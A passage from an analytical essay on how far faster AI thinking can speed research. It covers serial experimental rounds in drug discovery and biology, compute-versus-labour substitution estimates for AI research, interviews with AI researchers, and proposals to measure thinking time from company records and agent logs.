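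Dozens of rounds could fit into several months if they overlapped. Suppose a team starts a new batch of molecules every week and gets each batch's results five weeks later. It starts 52 batches a year, but each design can use results only from batches started at least five weeks earlier. The longest chain of designs in which each learns from the last therefore grows by only about ten a year, so counting batches would overstate its length by a factor of five.

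*Phenotypic Drug Discovery for Human African Trypanosomiasis* describes one search for drugs against sleeping sickness. Three chemists made 1,539 molecules in six years, starting from 11 basic molecular structures, called *scaffolds*. The team had enough people to work on only two or three scaffolds at a time. With the time split equally, each scaffold would have had about 16 months, enough for 14 five-week rounds of ten molecules each.

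With about 13 chemists, the programme could have worked on all 11 scaffolds at once and perhaps finished in 16 months instead of six years. It would have lost the chance to apply lessons from one scaffold to the next. More chemists than that could have made more molecules in each round, but they would still have had to wait for one round's results before designing the next round.

*Lead optimisation*, the stage in which chemists turn a promising molecule into a drug candidate, varies widely in length. *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* surveyed small antibiotic companies, four of which had finished this stage. One took less than a year, one took one to two years, and two took two to four years. At five weeks per round, these times range from ten rounds or fewer to about 40. Of seven companies still working on it, only one expected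 to need more than two years. These seven may have had easier projects or been too optimistic.

Teams may also complete more rounds than they need. *Balancing Molecular Size, Activity, Permeability, and Other Properties* (Beckers, Fechner and colleagues, 2024) examined the drug candidates that Novartis had chosen since 2005. In a substantial number of cases, chemists had made the eventual candidate rather early in its series of related molecules. Candidates were generally smaller and better at passing through membranes than the other molecules that reached animal tests, but molecules tended to become larger and worse at passing through membranes as optimisation went on.

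A team that recognised its best molecule immediately could have stopped sooner. However, the later rounds weren't necessarily wasted, because chemists may have to try to improve on a molecule before they can be confident it is the best.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Consider an invented programme that needs 20 rounds, each with two days of thinking and 26 days of making and testing.

| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Speed-up |
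|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 | 560 | 1.00 times |
| Instant thinking | 20 | 26 | 520 | 1.08 times |
| Making and testing twice as fast | 20 | 15 | 300 | 1.87 times |
| Half as many rounds | 10 | 28 | 280 | 2.00 times |
| Instant thinking and half as many rounds | 10 | 26 | 260 | 2.15 times |

The removable share is only 7%, because instant thinking saves 40 of the 560 days. Halving the number of rounds saves 280 days, because each round the chemists avoid saves 26 days of making and testing as well as two days of thought.

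Thinking for longer can therefore shorten the project. If the chemists spent four days on each round's decisions instead of two, they would finish sooner as long as the extra thought eliminated at least two of the 20 rounds.

Elebring, Gill and Plowright (2012), in *What is the most important approach in current drug discovery*, make a similar argument about whole programmes. They think choosing the right biological target and starting molecule matters far more than working efficiently. Choosing a target carefully can delay the start of a project but save time later, while trying to go faster can lead to superficial science and more failures. They don't measure how much time careful choices save.

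*Bridging the Gap* (Beal, 2015) offers a way to calculate how much thinking limits the work. The paper is about engineering living cells by changing their DNA, where a design takes minutes or hours and building and testing it can take days or weeks. Timing a single round would suggest that design hardly matters, because it leaves out the whole rounds wasted on designs that lead nowhere. Beal attributes the time spent on those rounds to design.

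Beal measures progress in bits, where learning one bit halves the number of designs that might still be right. Suppose engineers want a bacterium to produce five enzymes. For each enzyme they choose two control sequences, each from a set of ten, and they must also decide the order and direction of the genes. This gives 3.8 × 10¹³ possible designs, or 45.1 bits. If only one design works, then

expected rounds = 45.1 / average bits learned per round

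A round that identifies the right one of ten control sequences yields log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. At that rate the engineers need about 14 rounds. If they choose experiments that yield twice as much information, they need seven.

Testing more random designs is a poor substitute for choosing designs carefully in a problem this large. A screen of 10 billion random designs yields 0.0004 bits of information, because it rules out less than 0.03% of the possibilities. With three enzymes instead of five, engineers could test every possible design by screening fewer than 100 million.

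Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a simpler model of how AI helps with this kind of search. Scientists test molecules until they find one that binds to a particular protein. Each test succeeds with probability γ, so they need 1/γ tests on average. An AI model that raises γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 therefore cuts the average from 1,000 tests to 500. If the scientists test 50 molecules in each round, the average number of rounds falls from about 20 to about 10, much as in the invented programme.

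In this model, however, a failed test does not help scientists choose the next molecule. They could leave γ at 1 in 1,000, test 500 molecules at a time and still finish in an average of 2.5 rounds. More laboratory capacity can therefore replace better prediction. Real chemists learn from each round which structural changes help, and they can use that information only in later rounds.

Better choices also depend on earlier experiments. Beal thought that biological engineers lacked the models and measurements to predict which designs would work. AstraZeneca uses the results of its weekly assays to improve its predictions for molecules that nobody has made yet. By May 2019 the five assays had produced 229,354 results. If a later programme needs fewer rounds because of these predictions, it benefits from the molecules that earlier programmes made and tested.

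Chemists can also choose molecules that are quicker to make. Ryu describes a catalogue of 78 billion molecules that the chemical supplier Enamine makes to order, each by a known synthesis from materials in stock. AstraZeneca's ChatInvent, the AI system that He and colleagues describe, suggests new molecules and ways to make them. It could shorten the making step as well as the design step if its routes worked well.

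### Programmes that used AI to choose molecules

If AI improves chemists' choices, programmes that use it should need fewer rounds, but the reported results are in months and molecules, not rounds. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry*, a review, says that the team behind INS018_055, a drug from the AI company Insilico Medicine, synthesised fewer than 80 molecules and had a 30-month timeline. According to Ryu, the British company Exscientia took 12–15 months and made 150–250 molecules to reach candidates.

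These figures are impressive only compared with an ordinary programme, and sources disagree about what is ordinary. In an article about its work with Exscientia, the instrument maker Shimadzu gives much higher numbers than Ryu. Sygnature Discovery, which does drug research for other companies, gives a shorter time.

| Source of the comparison | Molecules in an ordinary programme | Time to a candidate |
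|---|---|---|
| Ryu | 500–1,200 | 4.5 years |
| *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* | 1,000–4,000 (implied) | – |
| Shimadzu | 2,500–5,000 | Often five years or more |
| Sygnature Discovery | – | About four years, or three for the best |

A programme that made 200 molecules would be 60% below the lowest figure in the table and 96% below the highest. The sleeping sickness chemists made about 140 molecules per scaffold, slightly fewer than Exscientia's total. A programme may have to try several scaffolds to get one candidate, so the result depends on whether the comparison includes molecules from the abandoned scaffolds.

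Differences in start and end dates can also distort the comparison. If Insilico's 30 months include preparing for trials, its chemists chose the candidate sooner than that, and comparing 30 months with four years understates their speed. If another programme counted its time only from when someone had found a promising molecule, comparing that time with four years would overstate the programme's speed.

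The number of molecules does not give the serial depth either, because 80 molecules could be two rounds of 40 or 20 rounds of four. If each round took five weeks and started after the last one ended, Exscientia's 12–15 months would fit 10–13 rounds, and Ryu's 4.5 years for an ordinary programme would fit 47. But Exscientia's rounds may have been shorter, and part of the 4.5 years goes to finding a starting molecule.

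Going from 4.5 years to 12–15 months is a speed-up of about four times. Faster thinking alone can't explain that if it would make Ryu's typical round only 1.13 times as fast. Fewer rounds, quicker laboratory work or easier projects must account for most of the difference. Ryu mainly credits better design, but companies choose which projects to start and which successes to publicise. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* warns that Insilico's reduction in the number of molecules doesn't yet apply to drug design in general.

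A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay about AI and science suggests a better comparison. In each of many screens, laboratories would test a few of an AI system's lower-ranked molecules alongside its top choices, with the same target, assay and chemists for both groups. The difference in success rates would estimate how much the ranking raises γ, the chance of success per test. It would not show how many rounds the ranking saves, because chemists also learn from the failures.

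### A sequence that better choices can't shorten

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria from nearly identical ancestors to watch them evolve. Each day his laboratory moved 1% of each population into a flask of fresh food, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). From the beginning, the flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on in the presence of oxygen. After roughly 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so.

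At 6.6 generations a day, 31,500 generations take 13 years even without interruptions. Each generation has to grow from the last, so generations can't be run in parallel. More flasks would show whether other populations evolve in the same way, but no population would reach generation 31,500 sooner.

Lenski's laboratory could have shortened the time per generation, since the bacteria spend part of each day without food. If they divided once an hour without a break, 31,500 generations would take 3.6 years. But bacteria that never ran out of food would face different conditions and might evolve differently. Experiments that AI agents run on computers have no minimum duration set by how fast organisms grow.

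Researchers who only wanted bacteria that eat citrate could try editing the genes or choosing conditions that favour the ability more strongly. Neither would answer Lenski's question of how bacteria evolve over thousands of generations when their environment stays the same.

In drug design, tests on living things have a similar minimum duration. Beal notes that an organism's biology determines how long a test inside it takes. Tests outside living cells can be faster, but the fastest still take hours. Beal expects that speeding up each test will give at most about a tenfold gain over typical tests on cell cultures.

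### Biology's waiting times and the case for fewer rounds

Blekhman's case against a rapid speed-up from AI is based on such waiting times. For example, some mouse models of disease give no useful result until the animals are old. Blekhman accepts that systems such as Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin can do in hours the reading, hypothesis formation and data interpretation that take a research team weeks or months, but argues that these activities take up too little of a project for their speed to matter much.

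That calculation keeps the number of experiments fixed. But Blekhman's list of delays includes failed experiments and protocols that need improvement, some of which better planning could prevent. In the invented drug programme, halving the number of rounds doubles the speed, even though thinking takes up only 7% of the time. Faster thinking could also lead to better choices, because a chemist who thought 100 times as fast could do 200 days of thinking at today's speed in each two-day design step.

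This reply is convincing where chemists waste rounds on choices they could have improved with existing data. It is much weaker where the data don't exist, and it doesn't apply to waiting for a mouse to age.

Sygnature Discovery argues that projects stall more often after the data arrive, while teams debate what to do, than during the experiments themselves. The company makes this case in an article based on an April 2026 talk by Allan Jordan, one of its vice presidents. It recommends deciding in advance what to do if a result is positive, negative or unclear. Chemists can do this while the experiment is running, which removes the delay without requiring anyone to think faster.

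If each round of the invented programme included another week of debate, instant thinking would make the programme 1.35 times as fast instead of 1.08. But Sygnature Discovery doesn't give measurements of these delays, and it sells services that promise faster discovery. Its main example is a cancer drug project with Storm Therapeutics that reached a candidate in under 18 months. That project also ran screens in parallel and tested unpurified molecules, so it doesn't show how much time quicker decisions saved.

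To match the most optimistic forecasts, chemists would have to choose well enough to eliminate nearly all the rounds. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could fit 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. To make the invented programme ten times faster with the same laboratory work in each round, chemists would have to find a candidate in two rounds instead of 20, even if their thinking took no time. A field can also progress faster by running more programmes at once, but that requires more laboratories and staff.

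## Machine-learning research at AI companies

Machine-learning research also goes in rounds, but its experiments are computations. A researcher at an AI company has an idea for making a model more capable or cheaper to train, writes code to try it, trains a model on the company's chips and reads the result. The training run and the wait for available chips are world-bound, while the other steps are thought-bound.

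Suppose a researcher spends one day designing an experiment, two coding it, three waiting for chips, three running it and one interpreting the results. The wait for chips depends partly on how the company spends its money.

| What the company provides | Thinking (days) | Queue (days) | Run (days) | Total (days) | Removable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present number of chips | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 40% |
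| Enough chips to end the queue | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 57% |
| The same, with twice as many chips per run | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 73% |

The company could also free chips for experiments by training smaller models for release. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on computing for training as for research in 2024. Moving some of that money to research would shorten the wait to run experiments, but OpenAI would then have less capable models to sell.

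The table follows a single experiment. If everyone at the company thought faster, they would submit more experiments and the queue would grow. At Bell Labs, faster thinking could have shortened the queues for reviewers, because the reviewers would have worked faster too. But chips that are always busy can't run more experiments. The company would gain only if its researchers chose better experiments or reduced the computing each one needed.

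When AI systems do the thinking, they also need chips for *inference*, the computing that runs a model after its training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an economic model of AI systems that help develop their successors, treats inference and experiments as separate uses of computing, either of which could face a shortage.

### Where researchers' time went in 2024

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Writing code, reproducing errors and monitoring training runs often took a lot of time. Some participants' accounts suggested that an AI agent able to code and debug well-defined experiments might take over half of their working hours.

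Nearly all these activities count as thinking, so the effort share would be close to 100%, as it was for the developers at Microsoft. This share barely reflects waiting, because a researcher can write the code for one experiment while another runs. Owen also relied on people's descriptions of their work, and suggested monitoring the work in detail as a next step.

The division of time is now out of date. AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Debugging still takes people some time, because OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

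Only two of the eight people interviewed in 2024 expected AI agents to turn a researcher's description into working code and experiments within five years. Two others expected a modest effect, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, some staff at leading companies were delegating all their coding to AI. Researchers who know their work well can still be poor at predicting how AI will change it, which is a reason for caution about interviews that ask them to imagine much larger changes.

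### Thirty fast copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee. In this scenario, each copy had the employee's skills but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much thinking. The computing available for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had enough extra chips to run the copies.

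Each researcher estimated how much faster a large past project would have gone. They then estimated how long the copies would need for progress that normally takes three years, ten years or some other period. The table shows their answers converted into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
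| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' progress |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly 35–120 | 20 times over 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' progress, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' progress, 5–10 over 10 |

Most of them thought the running time of experiments would be the main constraint, but they disagreed about how far the copies could get around it. Their estimates of four possible improvements show their reasons most clearly. Except for the figures on allocating resources, these estimates apply only to the experimental part of a project.

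| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.5–2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
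| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times | 1.05 times |

Researcher 1 expected a modest gain from everything. Researcher 2 added that changes to the model's architecture, its training data, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the precision of its arithmetic might each double the speed. The company would still need computing power to test such changes.

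Researcher 3 expected the largest gains from smaller experiments and from better use of staff and chips, though the estimate for staff and chips had a very wide range. In the most optimistic version, an eight-month project would take two to seven days. Even thinking 30 times faster, the copies would need longer than that if they followed the same plan one step at a time, so they would have to run fewer or smaller experiments or divide up the work.

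Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, but the next seven years' worth to take about three years, roughly twice the normal pace. One of the five researchers, whom Forethought doesn't identify by number, expected similar diminishing returns once the company had used up the readily available improvements and had no extra computing power.

Researcher 5, by contrast, estimated faster progress over the longer period. The four improvements multiply to only about a 1.5-times gain in experiments, so most of the speed-up must come from something else, which might be new ideas. One researcher expected a change as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, in the next 3–10 years, and thought that abundant thinking would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

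The researchers' estimates of project speedups imply very different shares of time spent thinking. If thinking takes up a share *r* of a project's time and becomes 30 times as fast, the project takes 1 − *r* + *r*/30 of its original time. Researcher 1's estimate of a 1.5-times speedup implies a share of 34%, and Researcher 4's estimate of a 10-times speedup implies 93%. These shares are probably too high, because some of the speedup would come from running different experiments, not from doing the same thinking faster.

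Much of the disagreement was about how well people already choose experiments. One researcher thought even nearly optimal choices wouldn't be much better than a competent researcher's, and another said noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Others thought the copies could read the entire research literature, or that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and the copies might pick more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to later work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas would succeed. That supports the more optimistic view, but doesn't show how much computing the better predictions would save.

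The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks. Forethought considers the interviewees' views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade. Coding is also faster now than it was at the time of the interviews. The interviewees said coding time delayed small experiments more than computing did, so companies have probably already achieved part of the gain the interviewees imagined.

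### The value of more thinking on the same chips

Economists approach the same question by asking how easily thinking, *L*, can replace computing, *K*. Bertolotti and colleagues assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 for professors' time and money. With equal weights on thinking and computing, the standard formula for the pace of progress is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity. An elasticity of 1 gives ρ = 0, where the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), and an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, so does *Y*.

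When ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much extra thinking alone can speed up progress. As *L* grows, *L*^ρ approaches zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, this limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so unlimited thinking would make progress at most 5.7 times as fast unless the company got more computing.

According to Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the figure of −0.4 comes from an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used that estimate because they knew of no good one for AI research. Davidson gives a range of about −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of ρ in general.

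| ρ | Elasticity | Speed-up from 900 times as much thinking | Speed-up from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 30 times | No limit |

Forethought summarises the five researchers' estimates as 2–20 times, which covers most of the range in the third column. Their answers therefore barely narrow down ρ, even if we ignore that their scenario allowed computing to grow as usual.

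More recent guesses are also far apart. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post about one of Anthropic's models, suggests that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. It criticises an Anthropic estimate that implies they would have to work around 40 times as fast. In the formula with equal weights, the first guess fits ρ = −0.4 and the second fits ρ = −1. The match is loose because overall progress also includes gains from buying more chips.

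### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies directly. They gathered data on staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that minimizes its research costs will respond by using more computing per employee, and the response will be larger if computing can more easily replace people's work.

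In the first specification, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing is associated with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee, so the elasticity is 2.6. Any elasticity above 1 means that more thinking can speed up research indefinitely without more chips.

The second specification replaces computing with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company can afford, meaning experiments close in scale to its largest training runs. Computing became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead.

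This specification gives an elasticity of −0.1, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With equal weights and 900 times as much thinking, the first specification predicts about 300 times as much effective research, and the second predicts no increase.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, as at OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity that the second specification is about. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. They also inferred many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites.

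The reported results are broadly similar when the calculation uses different years, wages and prices. However, one way of calculating the price of computing lowers the first estimate to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies a limit to what extra thinking can do, although at 0.89 that limit is very high.

Better thinking could help even if the second specification is right. That specification allows for researchers using experiments on small models to predict how a method will work in a large one. If experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this advantage constant, but AI systems might learn to make such predictions from smaller and smaller experiments. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still considered it unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs to remain useful.

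### The case for easier substitution

Davidson believes extra thinking would help AI research more than the manufacturing estimates suggest, and considers values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. Economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could increase it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, without allowing for workers who become cleverer or think faster.

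Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. A factory that doubles its workforce without buying machines will be crowded at first, but its managers may gradually find better ways to use everyone. Davidson suggests that AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years.

AI researchers also have options that a factory lacks. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early, build better tools around an existing model, or have AI systems produce training data. If any one of these methods works well, thinking will depend less on computing.

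After discussing such options with AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited thinking would speed up progress less than tenfold. Researcher 1 in the Forethought interviews might disagree, having expected 900 times as much thinking to speed up progress only 1.5–3 times. Davidson's arguments give good reasons to distrust the figure of 5.7, but they don't establish a different one. Even the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters, because 900 times as much thinking would speed up progress 10 times at −0.2 and 30 times at 0.

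A reader commenting on Davidson's essay questions the starting point of the calculation. The reader imagines a world with all its present chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the formula would predict that no number of brilliant colleagues could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob alone. But today's companies must already be progressing much faster than that.

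The equal weights make sense only if thinking and computing are about equally important at the start, which wouldn't be true for Bob. If computing has a weight of 25% instead of 50%, the limit for ρ = −0.4 rises from 5.7 times to 32 times. If the weight is 75%, the limit falls to 2.1 times. An estimate of ρ is therefore of little use without an estimate of the weights.

### A company with slow researchers

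Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, avoid the formula by comparing three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Similar to a leading AI company | Everyone world-class |
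| Total computing | Same | Same | Same |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp uses as much computing in its week as the other two use in total.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. They argue that AutomatedCorp should outpace NormalCorp by a similar factor, and their best guess is about 20 times. They assume that each extra researcher adds less in a larger company, so they increase the staff 50-fold in the second comparison but fivefold in the first.

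They argue that anyone who thinks having slower researchers would greatly hurt progress, but having faster ones would help little, has to explain why human researchers happen to think at about the speed where further gains stop mattering.

One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. A wheat farmer with the right amount of water for the land would lose most of the crop if the water fell by 99%, but would gain little from 100 times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this explains much. The computing used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research doesn't depend on keeping computing within a narrow range. Companies also can't buy employees who think 50 times as fast, so they can't have balanced spending on faster thinking against spending on chips.

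The comparison may exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap, however. SlowCorp would have over 600,000 chips per employee and only a week to use them, with methods developed for far fewer chips. A company that had always worked this way would probably have automated much more of its experimentation. The fair comparison is with that company, whose performance is hard to guess.

Another possible explanation is that what limits progress is the number of experiments companies can run near the size of the largest training runs. Computing has grown enormously since 2012, but so have those training runs, so companies can't necessarily run more of these experiments. If that explanation is right, the growth in computing doesn't show that research can adapt to having much more thinking per experiment.

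Some methods work only in larger models. One researcher in the Forethought interviews gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. Someone experimenting only on small models could wrongly conclude that the method was useless.

Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and he thinks they didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra researchers couldn't have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because companies hired many more researchers over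 the same period.

A company could also make its largest training run smaller, which would let it run more experiments near that size. It would give up some capability at first, but might recover it by improving its algorithms faster.

### Computations that have to wait for one another

Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore one advantage of AutomatedCorp, which is that it has time for long training runs. With 50 years available, it could spend five years training a model on 50,000 chips. A real company with fast AI researchers would have to fit the same run into a tenth of a year, which would require 2.5 million chips and would be possible only if the work could be split across that many.

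Trammell, whose robot factory example illustrates the same problem, argues that such limits could delay or prevent an acceleration. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but they don't shorten an experiment in which each computation depends on the result of the previous one, although faster chips would. A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) combinations.

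Chan, Winter and colleagues say training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important slow step. If developing each new model takes a year, including three months of training, instant thinking could let a company develop new models at most four times as often. The company could get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. Chan, Winter and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow steps such as training runs could limit progress.

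Thinking is also hard to divide among many researchers. Trammell points out that producing the same paper twice adds almost nothing to knowledge. A million AI researchers would need to plan different work, learn from one another's results and combine what they found. New copies could start with everything earlier copies knew, so companies could probably use many more AI researchers than human ones. But copies of the same model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr working on it than with 100 copies of Einstein.

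Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever allows researchers to work, or experiments to run, in parallel, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any time, this technology limits how much research effort a company can use productively. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly that limit rises.

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
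|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as much as in models without the limit |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology that the research is improving | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Its growth rate may rise, but doesn't keep rising |

Past growth in AI can't show which of these is most likely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually slowed technology more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. If so, companies have rarely reached the limit, and nobody knows how quickly it rises.

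Trammell has proposed a test that could measure the limit. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Each group would have the same amount of time, because research also slows down when the easy improvements run out. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much such software could raise the limit. But because NanoGPT is small, the results would reveal more about coordination than about training runs that last for months.

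### Records that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Three are directly relevant to how much of the work is thinking.

For *time allocation*, software would record how researchers divide their time among activities such as coding, designing experiments, reading papers and checking the work of AI systems. This would give an effort share in far more detail than Owen's interviews. Like the observers of the chemists in 1957, the software would miss some thinking, such as thinking done away from the screen.

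*Compute distribution* is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal AI agents, customers and other uses. Companies probably already record most of this information to manage costs, but they are unlikely to publish it because competitors could use it to learn about their resources and plans.

*Capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. On its own it could be misleading, since computing is used for both experiments and thinking by AI systems. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff, giving a capital share of 80%. If $2 billion of the computing runs AI researchers, thinking accounts for 40% of the spending, not the 20% that the capital share suggests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend looking at capital share and compute distribution together, which would make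 this calculation possible.

They also suggest asking staff how much AI speeds up their work, but warn that their answers are subjective. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this kind of evidence weak when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It criticised the sample size, questions and framing of the company's staff survey.

Time-tracking software needs a good list of activities, and Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) offers one with more than 60 tasks in six categories. The title refers to the American government's database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. "Monitoring runs", for example, covers watching a training run, noticing problems and getting it working properly again. The list scores each task from 0, if AI adds nothing, to 5, if AI does it with little or no human involvement.

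The list doesn't weight the tasks by how many hours they take, so an average score wouldn't show how much work AI has taken over. Suppose AI could instantly do 54 of 60 tasks, but the remaining six took half of researchers' time. AI would have automated 90% of the tasks, yet the researchers could do at most twice as much work. Combining the list with time-tracking data would solve this problem.

Even that combination would give only an effort share. Calculating a removable share would also require a record of the times and dependencies of every experiment, like the one Wang wants for chip design. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much their progress is held up by experiments and training runs. The software that assigns jobs to chips could probably show when each experiment entered the queue, started and finished, but researchers or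 their AI agents would have to record when they looked at the result and how one experiment led to another.

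## Research run by AI agents, read from their logs

An *agent* here is a language model that can run commands, so it can edit training code, submit a job to a cluster of chips and read the result. Software can record when each of these actions happens, and AI companies mostly lack such records for their staff.

Four timestamps per experiment are enough to calculate a thought-bound share: when the agent began working on the experiment, when it submitted the job, when the job started and when the job ended. The first gap is thinking, the second is queueing and the third is the run. To calculate serial depth, the log also has to record which earlier results the agent used to choose each experiment. An experiment chosen without earlier results has a depth of 1. Any other experiment is one level deeper than the deepest experiment whose results the agent used to choose it.

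Here is an invented log of five experiments by two agents, with times in hours.

| Experiment | Results used | Thinking | Queue | Run | Result ready | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| B | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | A | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| D | B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| E | C and D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

The critical path runs back from the last result, at each step through whichever input arrived latest. E had to wait for C, and C had to wait for A. Thinking took two of the 12 hours on that path, a critical-path share of 17%. If thinking were instant and the queue stayed the same, the work would take ten hours, so the removable share is also 17%. When a single agent runs one experiment at a time, both shares equal thinking time divided by elapsed time.

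The labels in a log can be wrong, though. An agent waiting for its language model's servers looks as if it is thinking, and a job that has reserved a chip looks as if it is running even when the chip is idle. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which over a thousand agent sessions searched for better programs for AI chips. Early on, agents had reserved every chip and about five requests were waiting for each one, yet the chips were busy only 13% of the time. Each reservation also covered a start-up of 12–15 seconds and the time spent preparing the program on an ordinary processor. After the developers moved the preparation out of the reservation and made several other changes, the agents evaluated 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same chips.

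### One agent over ten weeks

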